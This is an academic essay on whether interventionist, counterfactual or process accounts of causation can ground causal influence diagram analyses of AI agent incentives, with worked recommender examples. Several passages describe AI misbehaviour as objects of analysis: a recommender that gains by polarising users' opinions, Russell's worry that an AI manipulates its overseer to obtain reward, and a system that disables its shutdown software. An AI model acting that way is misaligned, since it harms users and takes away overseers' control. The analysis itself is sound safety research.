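# Which philosophical account of causation can ground formal analyses of agent incentives

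## What incentive analysis computes and what it assumes about causes

Incentive analysis is a method in artificial intelligence research for working out what an agent would benefit from knowing and from changing. The analyst starts from a description of the agent's goal and surroundings, and assumes that the agent is competent enough to choose whatever serves the goal best. The analysis does not depend on how the agent works inside. For example, a recommender system rewarded for each click can do better if it knows its users' tastes. It may also do better by altering those tastes, which its designers would want to know before releasing it.

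The main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decision, the outcomes that count towards its goal and other relevant variables, with arrows for the causal relations among them. The analyst traces paths through the graph to find which incentives are possible, so every conclusion depends on the causal claims the arrows represent. Philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of what such claims mean. Which of these accounts incentive analysis can rely on depends on what the analysis computes and what causal assumptions each result requires.

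Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1980s, but at first they did not require every arrow to be causal. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) made all the arrows causal and applied the diagrams to AI systems. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) combined the diagrams with Pearl's structural causal models, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues, 2021) set out four incentive concepts with a graphical test for each. More recently, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes language-model agents that draw a diagram of their task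 before acting and revise it as they go, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Models, interventions and decisions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and one exogenous term. The exogenous term stands for everything the modeller left out, and nothing in the model influences it. A probability distribution over the exogenous terms supplies all of the model's randomness, because the functions determine every variable once those terms are fixed. Carey and colleagues also assume that the exogenous terms are independent of one another. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

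In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects attendance, and both the online version and attendance affect the students' test results.

An intervention replaces the function for one variable and leaves the other functions unchanged. A hard intervention sets the variable to a constant. In Pearl's notation, do(online = yes) puts the lecture online regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. A soft intervention substitutes a different function, such as a rule that puts the lecture online whenever it snows. Intervening differs from observing. If lecturers tend to go online in flu season, online lectures will coincide with low attendance even if no student stays home because of the recording. The operation do(online = yes) removes the arrow from flu season to the lecture, which isolates the recording's effect. Defining interventions this way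 presupposes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, an assumption philosophers call modularity.

A variable's potential response is the value it would take under an intervention. Potential responses can be nested, as when Carey and colleagues consider what the test result would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. This nested counterfactual isolates the part of the effect that goes through attendance.

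We can also use structural causal models to answer questions about individual cases. Suppose that students attend unless the lecture is online and they dislike early mornings. Anna missed an online lecture, and we want to know whether she would have come had it been offline. We first infer the value of an exogenous term from her absence, namely that she dislikes early mornings. We then intervene to make the lecture offline, keep her dislike fixed, and recompute, which shows that she would have come. A table of attendance rates would not be enough for this inference, because it applies what we learned about the actual case to the hypothetical one.

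A causal influence diagram adds an agent to such a model by sorting the variables into chance variables, decisions and utilities. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of the utilities, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing. The decision lacks a function until the agent adopts a policy (also called a decision rule), which assigns an action to each possible set of observations. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram and its functions form an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can intervene as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. An intervention made after the agent has settled on a policy can still change the action, because the policy responds to what the agent observes, but it comes too late to change the policy.

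### Four ways in which a variable can matter to an agent

The tests in *Agent Incentives* use only the diagram's graph. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits the arrows produces it. Failing the test therefore rules out the incentive for every such choice, while passing shows only that the incentive is possible. The proofs cover diagrams with a single decision.

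A variable has value of information if observing it before choosing would let the agent achieve a strictly higher expected utility. The definition applies only to variables that the decision does not influence, since an agent cannot observe the results of a choice before making it.

The corresponding test uses d-separation, Pearl's rule for telling from a causal graph whether learning one variable can give an observer information about another, given what the observer already knows. The rule checks every path between the two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. Where a path passes straight through a variable (A → B → C) or forks at it (A ← B → C), observing B closes the path. Where two arrows meet head to head (A → B ← C), the path stays closed unless the observer learns B or something that B influences. For example, suppose burglars and small earthquakes can both set off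 an alarm. A householder who cannot hear the alarm learns nothing about burglars from news of an earthquake, but one who hears it ringing then has less reason to suspect burglars, because the earthquake would explain the noise. Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open, and d-separated if none is.

A diagram admits value of information for a variable if and only if the variable is d-connected to a utility that the decision can influence, given the decision and the agent's other observations. If every path is closed, the variable adds nothing to what the agent already knows about any utility it can influence. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it receives a step count instead. The step count is useful because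 physical activity affects both it and fitness, and the path between them stays open while physical activity is unobserved. An estimate of walking distance computed from the step count is not useful, because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already has.

An optimal policy can ignore any observation that fails this test. *Agent Incentives* calls the diagram without the arrows from such observations into the decision the minimal reduction. Two of the other tests use this reduced diagram.

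A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. More exactly, X has positive value of control if the agent can achieve strictly higher expected utility by choosing both its policy and a new function for X, with the same inputs as the old one, than by choosing its policy alone. A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. Influence travels only forward along the arrows, so without such a path, changing X cannot affect the payoff. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who consults the weather forecast before watering his lawn. He would gain by controlling the weather or by making the forecast more accurate, but not by controlling the arrival of his newspaper, because its only path to the grass runs through an observation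 he can ignore.

Carey and colleagues saw a fault in the two older concepts, value of control and value of information, which can apply even to things the agent cannot influence or observe. Mr Jones, for example, cannot control the weather. Similarly, a chess program always has value of control for its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. A pilot has value of information for the aircraft's altitude, even if the altimeter is broken beyond repair. Both statements are true, but neither helps much in predicting what the program or the pilot will do. The remaining concepts take account of what the agent can observe and influence.

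A variable X has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the agent's decision under some setting of the exogenous terms. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. A change in X must therefore reach the decision through an observation that an optimal policy has to use. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that designers often want a response incentive, for instance on a shutdown command.

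In other cases, designers want the system to have no response incentive. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if it would have been the same had the attribute been different. *Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. The paper's example is a system that predicts students' grades and observes their gender and high school. Gender does not help the prediction, so the minimal reduction omits the arrow from gender to the decision. High school does help, and race influences which school a student attends, so race has a response incentive although the system never observes it. Race has no value of information in this diagram, because the school already conveys whatever race would reveal. If the system can no longer observe the school, race has value of information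 but no response incentive, so the incentive to be unfair is gone. Checking only for value of information would therefore give the wrong answer about unfairness in both versions.

The last and most demanding concept is the instrumental control incentive. Write X(d) for the value X would take if the agent chose d. X has an instrumental control incentive if, in some situation the agent may face and for some alternative choice d, replacing X with X(d) while otherwise leaving the actual decision in place would change expected utility, and this holds under every optimal policy. The condition is E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U], where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that has all the remaining effects. The incentive is present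 if the first copy affects utility.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X(d) equals X, and if none leads from X to a utility, replacing X changes no payoff. The concept excludes side effects, so an agent whose best policy happens to heat the room has no instrumental control incentive on the temperature if no payoff depends on it.

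The theory is less complete when there are several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt) gave the first complete test for value of information with more than one decision, for a class of diagrams in which the agent remembers enough of what it did and saw. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), took a further step towards a test for when losing an observation leaves the agent worse off.

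### A recommender in numbers

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a content recommender that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions. The paper does not specify the functions, so suppose that political posts leave a user polarised with probability 0.6 and apolitical posts with probability 0.1, and that the probability of a click is as follows.

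| | Polarised user | Moderate user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Political posts then yield a click with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and apolitical posts with probability 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.49, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

If the recommender shows political posts but users hold the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, only a tenth of users are polarised, and the click probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. This differs from the 0.60 obtained when political posts also shape opinions, so the user's opinion has an instrumental control incentive. Switching from apolitical to political posts without changing opinions lowers the click probability by 0.14, from 0.49 to 0.35. The change in opinions then raises it by 0.25, so the recommender does better with political posts only because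 they change users' opinions.

The definition requires only that the effect through opinion make some difference to utility, not that it decide the choice. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that is closer to the ordinary idea of an aim. It checks whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. In this case, the answer depends on the level at which we hold opinions fixed. If a tenth of users are polarised whatever the recommender shows, apolitical posts win by 0.49 to 0.35, but if six tenths are, political posts win by 0.60 to 0.44. To apply the test, someone therefore has to specify what opinions would be without the recommender's influence.

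The same example illustrates the other concepts. If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would polarise everyone, show political posts and get 0.80, so opinion also has value of control. To illustrate value of information, suppose half of the users are impressionable and half are settled. Political posts always polarise impressionable users and polarise settled users with probability 0.2; apolitical posts polarise impressionable users with probability 0.2 and never polarise settled users. The average probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.1. Political posts yield 0.80 for an impressionable user and 0.40 for a settled user, while apolitical posts yield 0.48 and 0.50 respectively. A recommender that cannot tell the users apart shows everyone political posts and gets 0.60. If it can tell them apart, it shows political posts only to impressionable users and gets 0.65. Knowing the user's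 type therefore adds 0.05 in clicks, because it identifies the people whom political posts will change. Once the recommender observes the type, its optimal policy varies with it, and the type has a response incentive. Without any observation that depends on the type, the type still has value of information but no response incentive.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from posts through changed opinions to utility, and so removes the incentive to change those opinions. It works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, and its predictions do not reflect the changes that earlier posts have made to the user's opinions. The paper relates the same pattern to computer scientist Stuart Russell's larger worry that an advanced AI system would manipulate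 its objective or its human overseer to obtain reward. In the diagrams, this would be an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

### Why the arrows have to be causal

Analysts cannot avoid these commitments by using just any diagram that gives the right probabilities. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows this with examples small enough to check by hand.

An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1. In one diagram, X copies D and utility is X + D. In another, X still copies D, but utility is 2 × D and no arrow leads from X to utility. The two models give the same joint distribution under every policy, because in both X is 1 and utility is 2 when the agent chooses 1, and both are 0 when it chooses 0. No amount of data on the agent's choices and their results could therefore show which diagram is correct.

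The two models nevertheless differ in their incentives. The best choice is D = 1 in both. The test for an instrumental control incentive is whether utility changes when X is set to the value it would have had under D = 0, while D itself stays at 1. If utility is X + D, it falls from 2 to 1, so X has the incentive. If utility is 2 × D, it stays at 2, so X has none. The appendix also claims that X has positive value of control in the diagram with the extra arrow, which is right only if X can take values above 1. If X is limited to 0 and 1, it already has its best value whenever the agent chooses well, so controlling it adds nothing, even though the diagram allows for positive value of control.

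Another pair of diagrams differs only in the direction of one arrow. In the first, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X copies Y, and utility is X + D. In the second, X varies at random and Y copies X. Again the joint distributions agree under every policy. If Y determines X, an agent able to set Y would fix it at 1 and raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 2. If X determines Y, setting Y does not affect utility. The appendix uses this pair to show that response incentives also depend on the direction of arrows, but with this utility D = 1 is best whatever the agent observes, so no response incentive arises. One does arise if the agent observes X and instead earns 1 for matching it. Every optimal policy then copies X, so an intervention on Y changes the agent's choice if Y determines X but not if X determines Y.

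Older work on influence diagrams, notably by Heckerman and Shachter, had a weaker requirement: arrows must be causal only downstream of the decision, and even there only in part. All four diagrams meet it. This requirement may well be enough for choosing the best action, since the two diagrams in each pair agree on the expected utility of every policy. It is not enough for determining what the agent has an incentive to control, because that concerns changes to the environment that no policy in the record brings about. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, citing a result by Miller and colleagues, conclude more generally that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model.

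An analyst may need causal knowledge even to draw the arrows that lead into the utilities. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) argues that causal facts constrain utility, which decision theorists usually treat as only a record of preferences. For example, taking a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache because that person believes the pill relieves headaches. If they learn that it does nothing, they should stop letting its value depend on whether they have a headache. Vassend turns this idea into a rule for deciding which dependencies an influence diagram should include. If this is right, an analyst who is mistaken about causes will also misdraw the part of the diagram that represents the agent's goals.

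### How much causal knowledge each concept needs

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can expect when we observe something, such as how often users who see political posts click. Intervention concerns what would happen if we did something, such as how often users would click if the recommender showed all of them political posts. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether a user who saw a political post and clicked would have clicked on an apolitical one. Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds.

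Facts at one level generally do not determine the facts at the level above. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes each step up as requiring strictly stronger assumptions or data, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues to the same effect. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes a special case in which the model is fully deterministic and the facts about interventions determine the counterfactuals. To infer the effects of interventions from associations, researchers still have to restrict the range of models they consider, often using expert knowledge.

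Value of information requires the least causal knowledge of the four incentive concepts. An analyst who knows how outcomes are distributed under each policy can calculate what one more observation would be worth, whichever way the arrows among the other variables point. In the appendix's example, reversing the arrow between X and Y does not change the value of information. The only causal knowledge required is the effect of the agent's own choice. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that control, by contrast, depends on causal direction: rain and wet ground are evidence of each other, but wetting the ground does not make it rain.

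Value of control is an interventional quantity. It compares the best the agent can do now with the best it could do with a new function for X. An experimenter who could install that function could in principle measure the difference.

Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are counterfactual. The definition of a response incentive compares the decision the agent makes with the decision it would have made had X been different, with every exogenous term held at the same value. This is not quite the same as comparing average behaviour in two groups of cases. An instrumental control incentive combines two situations in one quantity: the posts that result from what the recommender does, and the opinions that would have resulted had it done something else. Calculating the figure of 0.35 required the independence assumption as well as probabilities that experiments could supply.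 If some unmodelled trait, such as irritability, made people both easier to polarise and quicker to click, the users whom apolitical posts would have polarised might click at unusual rates. Multiplying the probabilities would then no longer be valid, and experiments might not settle the answer.

This is awkward because the counterfactual concepts correct the faults of the other two. Incentive concepts that better predict what an agent will do with its powers also require more assumptions about causes.

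### What an account of causation has to supply

The arrows in a causal influence diagram represent general causation, a dependence between variables that holds across a range of cases, such as the tendency of political posts to polarise. Actual causation is a relation between particular events, such as when one post turns one user against a neighbour. The graphical tests deal only with general causation. Someone investigating what a system did on a particular occasion, and why, needs to know about actual causation, which the general facts do not always determine.

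Three philosophical accounts of causation are candidates for grounding formal incentive analysis. On the interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. On the counterfactual account, best known in David Lewis's version, an event caused an outcome if, roughly, the outcome would not have happened without it. On the process account, a cause must be physically connected to its effect, passing it something such as energy or momentum along a continuous process.

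The interventionist and counterfactual accounts both concern what would happen if things were different, but they construct the alternative differently. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) contrasts Pearl, who changes a specified mechanism and computes the consequences, with Lewis, who looks for the possible world closest to ours in which the supposition is true. Incentive research has followed Pearl. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues define the direction of an arrow by the rule that an external intervention on a variable affects variables downstream of it but none upstream. This is a choice about how to interpret the diagrams, and the success of the mathematics does not by itself justify it, because the theorems hold for any functions that fit the graph, whatever one takes them to represent.

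An account of causation has to meet three demands to ground incentive analysis. One is to explain what someone asserts by drawing an arrow from posts to opinions, or by leaving out the arrow from X to utility when the data would look the same either way. The account has to explain this for decisions and utilities as well as for ordinary physical variables, even though a utility may be just a number in a training program.

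An account of causation must also give some reason to think that real systems permit the inferences used in incentive analysis. The soundness proofs infer from a missing path that an incentive is missing, and the recommender calculation replaces a user's opinion while keeping the click probabilities for each combination of post and opinion. These steps rely heavily on modularity. If changing people's opinions also changed how they respond to a given post at a given level of polarisation, the calculated value of 0.35 would not correspond to anything in the real system.

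The remaining demand is for a way to find out whether the arrows are right. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its method requires the causal relations to be known, but replies that many of them follow from the design of the agent and its objective. This is true of some arrows. The engineers who build a recommender know that clicks affect its reward because they wrote the reward. But the design doesn't tell them whether a month of political posts polarises the people who read them. They need outside evidence for that arrow, and the worrying incentive depends entirely on it.

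## The interventionist account: causes as means of changing their effects

The interventionist account of causation starts from the idea that if one thing causes another, changing the cause in the right way would change the effect. Barometer readings fall before storms, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down, so the reading does not cause the storm. Philosophers have connected causation with manipulation since the first half of the twentieth century. The best-known current version comes from James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, in at least some background circumstances.

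The intervention can be hypothetical. As Woodward explains in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, someone who infers from purely observational evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is making a claim about what would happen if an experiment were run.

Woodward distinguishes total causes from direct causes. X is a total cause of Y if an intervention on X alone would change Y. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if an intervention on X would change Y while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. In his example, the contraceptive pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, giving women the pill would leave the rate of thrombosis unchanged, so the pill would not be a total cause of thrombosis.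 It would still be a direct cause, because it would change the risk if an experimenter also held pregnancy fixed.

The arrows in a causal influence diagram represent direct causes in this sense. In the recommender example, switching to political posts lowers the click probability by 0.14 directly and raises it by 0.25 through changed opinions. If both figures were 0.14, an experimenter who varied only the posts would see no change in clicks and might wrongly conclude that posts have no influence on them.

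### Which changes count as interventions

Some ways of changing X give misleading evidence about its effects. Air pressure influences both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so someone who changes the reading by changing the air pressure also changes the chance of a storm. Requiring the person to act freely does not solve the problem. Woodward's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*, describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and freely chooses to set the dial to match, so the reading still predicts storms. In another case, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, but the act of giving it has a placebo effect that helps them recover.

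Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on whatever used to influence it.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

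Changing the reading by changing the air pressure violates M2, and so does the drug trial. The experimenter who matches the dial to the pressure violates M3, because the pressure influences both the setting and the storm. If the experimenter instead sets the dial by a coin toss, the correlation between readings and storms disappears.

The same mistakes are easy to make with a recommender. Suppose researchers want to know whether polarisation makes users click more on political posts. If they polarise people by showing them political posts, they violate M2, since the posts also affect clicks directly. If they choose the platform's most active users for the polarising treatment, they violate M3, since active users click more whatever their opinions. They need another way to change opinions, such as randomly assigning users to discussion groups off the platform, and good reason to think the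 groups affect clicks only through opinions.

None of the four conditions mentions people. A natural event can meet them, which is why scientists speak of natural experiments, and a deliberate human action can fail to meet them. Whether an agent's own choice meets them is a separate question.

### Setting a variable and being able to change it

Pearl's interventions are less demanding than those defined by M1 to M4. The analyst replaces X's function with a constant and need not suppose that anything could cause the change. Woodward calls this a setting intervention. M1 to M4 describe a cause of the change, which raises the question of whether such a cause is possible.

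With a setting intervention, we can test the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides by putting in a different value for the moon's pull and calculating the tides. M1 to M4 are harder to satisfy, because any physical process able to shift the moon, such as the movement of another massive object, might also pull on the oceans and so violate M2. Woodward answers that an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as we can use a well-supported theory, in this case Newton's, to work out what would happen if the moon's pull changed and nothing else interfered.

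Other variables are harder to defend, because we have no clear idea what changing them would involve. One can write a model in which an animal's species determines whether it is warm-blooded, and then set the species of a kitten to "lizard". It is unclear what it would mean for this kitten to be a lizard, even though the model will return an answer. Some statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, have held that causal claims lack a clear meaning when they are about things nobody could manipulate even in principle. Proposed examples include race and gender.

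This affects one of the main examples in *Agent Incentives*, where race has a response incentive because it influences which school a student attends. The proof requires only a setting intervention on race. If the statisticians are right, the result has no clear meaning until the analyst replaces race with something we can coherently imagine changing, such as where lenders allowed the student's family to buy a house. The theorems hold under either notion of intervention, but an analyst who wants to warn a designer about an incentive has reason to prefer the more demanding notion, because the designer cannot check a warning that rests on an incoherent supposition.

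### Why the account suits incentive analysis

Incentive analysts already define their concepts by interventions, so they can adopt this account without changing their definitions. The account also gives a definite meaning to arrows whose presence observation cannot settle, such as the arrow from X to utility that distinguishes two of the models in the appendix to *Agent Incentives*. By Woodward's definition of a direct cause, the arrow means that changing X while holding the decision D fixed would change utility. This is true if utility is X + D and false if it is 2 × D. The definition applies even if utility is only a number in a training program, because an engineer can overwrite X in memory, leave D unchanged and read the reward.

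The interventionist account also suits the analysis of incentives because analysts want to know what an agent could gain by changing things, and interventionists understand causes as means of changing their effects.

The interventionist account also covers omissions. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure counts as a cause because an intervention that made the gardener water it would have changed the outcome. The same goes for double prevention, where one thing stops another from preventing an effect. Woodward's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes an enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. Lactose interferes with a molecule that would otherwise block production of the enzyme. No energy transfer or continuous process connects the lactose to the enzyme, but adding or removing lactose changes whether the bacterium makes the enzyme, and biologists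 treat the relationship as causal. Similar cases arise in AI safety, where a system may keep running because nobody sent a shutdown command, or because it disabled the software that would have stopped it.

### Testing an arrow

The definition of a direct cause also describes how to test for one by experiment, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned it into a procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether W directly causes V, an experimenter intervenes on every variable except V, then changes the value of W while holding the other interventions fixed. If the distribution of V changes for any pair of values of W, under any setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. Repeating this for every ordered pair of variables produces the whole graph.

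With the numbers from the recommender example, four of the six tests would go as follows.

| Arrow tested | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts → opinion | Clicks | Apolitical to political posts | Share of polarised users rises from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Posts → clicks | Opinion, at polarised | Apolitical to political posts | Click probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Opinion → clicks | Posts, at political | Moderate to polarised | Click probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 |
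| Clicks → opinion | Posts, at political | No click to click | Share of polarised users stays at 0.6 |

The remaining two tests check for arrows into the posts, and find none if the recommender observes nothing before choosing.

The procedure can miss an arrow, although Kenton and colleagues state that it always returns the correct graph, even for models with cycles, and that this follows immediately from the definitions. They draw an arrow from W to V whenever V's function depends on W, but the experimenter sees only V's distribution. Suppose political posts polarise exactly half of all users, and apolitical posts polarise the other half. Every user's opinion then depends on the posts, but half of the users in each arm of the experiment end up polarised, so the procedure misses the arrow. It finds the arrow if the experimenter can tell the two halves apart and includes the difference as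 a variable.

The procedure also requires many experiments. With n two-valued variables, the experimenter has to observe each one under all 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings of the others. That makes 12 experimental conditions for three variables and 5,120 for ten. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster methods exist, though they usually require stronger assumptions. More seriously, someone must first specify how to measure and set every variable. This is easy for a line of code but difficult for a user's opinions, where any violation of M1 to M4 could spoil the result.

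Experimenters can use the same method to find out which variables are decisions. In an example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left. For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy in this way if its actions influenced the world differently. The account can therefore explain decisions and utilities by interventions too, but these are interventions on the rules that connect variables, and rules that adapt to one another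 are hard to reconcile with modularity.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has objected that interventionists mistake one way of testing causal claims for what those claims mean. Woodward replies that his account allows any kind of evidence, including purely observational data. In his view, the evidence supports a claim about what would happen under an intervention.

### What a robust agent must have learned

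Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to perform well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This suggests that capable agents, like the analysts and experimenters who use interventions, need to know about them.

The agent makes one decision and has one utility. Its environment is a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The environment changes through local interventions, or random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable's value without reference to any other variable, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. The agent learns which change has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment. If its policy is optimal after every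 such change, these policies alone determine the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a patient is ill and observes nothing beforehand. We cure patients at random with probability r and tell the agent what r is. If patients were originally ill with probability p, they are now ill with probability (1 − r) × p, and an optimal agent switches from guessing "ill" to guessing "healthy" when this falls below one half. Suppose the agent switches at r = 0.375 when we vaccinate nobody and at r = 1/6 when we vaccinate everyone. Then p is 0.8 without vaccination and 0.6 with it, so we can infer from the agent's guesses both that there is an arrow from vaccination to illness and how strong it is. The full proof also relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

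Richens and Everitt assume that the agent can cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, and that its decision does not affect the environment variables that influence utility. They also assume that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The theorem covers "almost all" environments. One exception is an environment in which a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and only the average matters to the agent. The result holds approximately for an agent that falls slightly short of the best achievable utility. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing from the recovered model. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out nearly optimal policies.

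The paper illustrates this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. Without a chance to experiment, the doctor can make good decisions only by knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents will therefore have models good enough to support formal definitions of incentives, deception and harm, and that researchers could extract these models from the agents. The theorem supports this only in part. It assumes that the environment has a causal structure and that changes to it are interventions, and shows that robust competence in such an environment requires knowledge of what interventions would do. It therefore cannot show that interventionism is the right account of causation. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, so it excludes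 every case in which an agent has an instrumental control incentive on an environment variable, including the recommender's incentive to polarise. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that handles tools in an industrial plant.

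*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives a world model from the variety of an agent's goals. The agent pursues goals with many steps in a fixed environment that it fully observes. Researchers can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and noting which it pursues. If, on goals of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, the error in this estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.11 with goals of 51 steps and 0.05 with goals of 201 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned such a model.

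Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions, which require good performance on average instead of on every goal and allow policies that involve chance. Nayebi also proved that even if an agent performs perfectly on all of these goals, its behaviour reveals only what would happen under each action separately. It does not in general determine how the result of one action relates to the result another action would have had in the same case. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives depend on such relations, so a model extracted from an agent would not be enough to establish them.

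Two papers from June 2026 bring the theory closer to real systems. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that the agent is told what has changed, so the agent must infer the change from its own experience and remember it. *World Models in Pieces* argues that expecting a general agent's model to be accurate everywhere is unrealistic, and that a single poorly modelled step can dominate a worst-case guarantee while rarely affecting performance. A recommender's general competence therefore does not show that it has learned how posts affect opinions.

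### The charge of circularity

M1 to M4 use the word "cause" throughout, so nobody could use them to explain causation to someone who lacked the concept. Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causal facts to anything else. Strandin's doctoral thesis *Taking Control* (2020) argues that this circularity is vicious and that the account can neither define causation nor explain what causal claims mean.

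Woodward replies that the four conditions do not mention whether X causes Y. To test whether polarisation affects clicks, researchers have to know how they assigned users to discussion groups and whether the groups affect clicks other than through polarisation. They do not have to know already whether polarisation affects clicks; if they did, experiments could never teach us anything new. Pearl's definition is more exposed to the objection, because his interventions leave all other mechanisms intact, including any that connects X to Y. Woodward adds that the account cannot be empty, since it contradicts other accounts. For example, it implies that omissions can be causes, which process theorists typically deny.

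This reply works for any single causal claim, but researchers must have got the causal knowledge they bring to an experiment from somewhere, and any earlier experiments that supplied it also relied on causal knowledge. In practice the regress stops at things like random number generators, which nobody seriously suspects of responding to users' opinions. Stopping there is enough to test whether an arrow is right, but it does not fully explain what an arrow means. Strandin concludes that part of Woodward's theory survives as a sound theory of what we can learn by intervening, even if it does not tell us what causation is, and this seems fair. Incentive analysts can accept this limit because they always have some causal knowledge when they start drawing a diagram.

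### Changing an opinion changes what it consists of

Another objection concerns high-level variables. A person's opinions depend on the state of their brain and cannot change unless it does. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that on Woodward's account such high-level properties cannot cause anything that their physical basis causes. Applied to the recommender, his argument implies that the user's opinions do not cause clicks. The user's brain state influences clicks and does not lie on a causal path from the intervention through opinion to clicks, so M4 requires an intervention on opinion with respect to clicks to leave the brain state unchanged. No such intervention is possible, because opinion cannot change unless the brain state does. Baumgartner notes that this argument needs weaker premises than older arguments that physical causes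 leave nothing for mental causes to do.

If the argument is sound, incentive analysis loses most of the variables that make it worth doing, such as opinions, trust and an overseer's approval.

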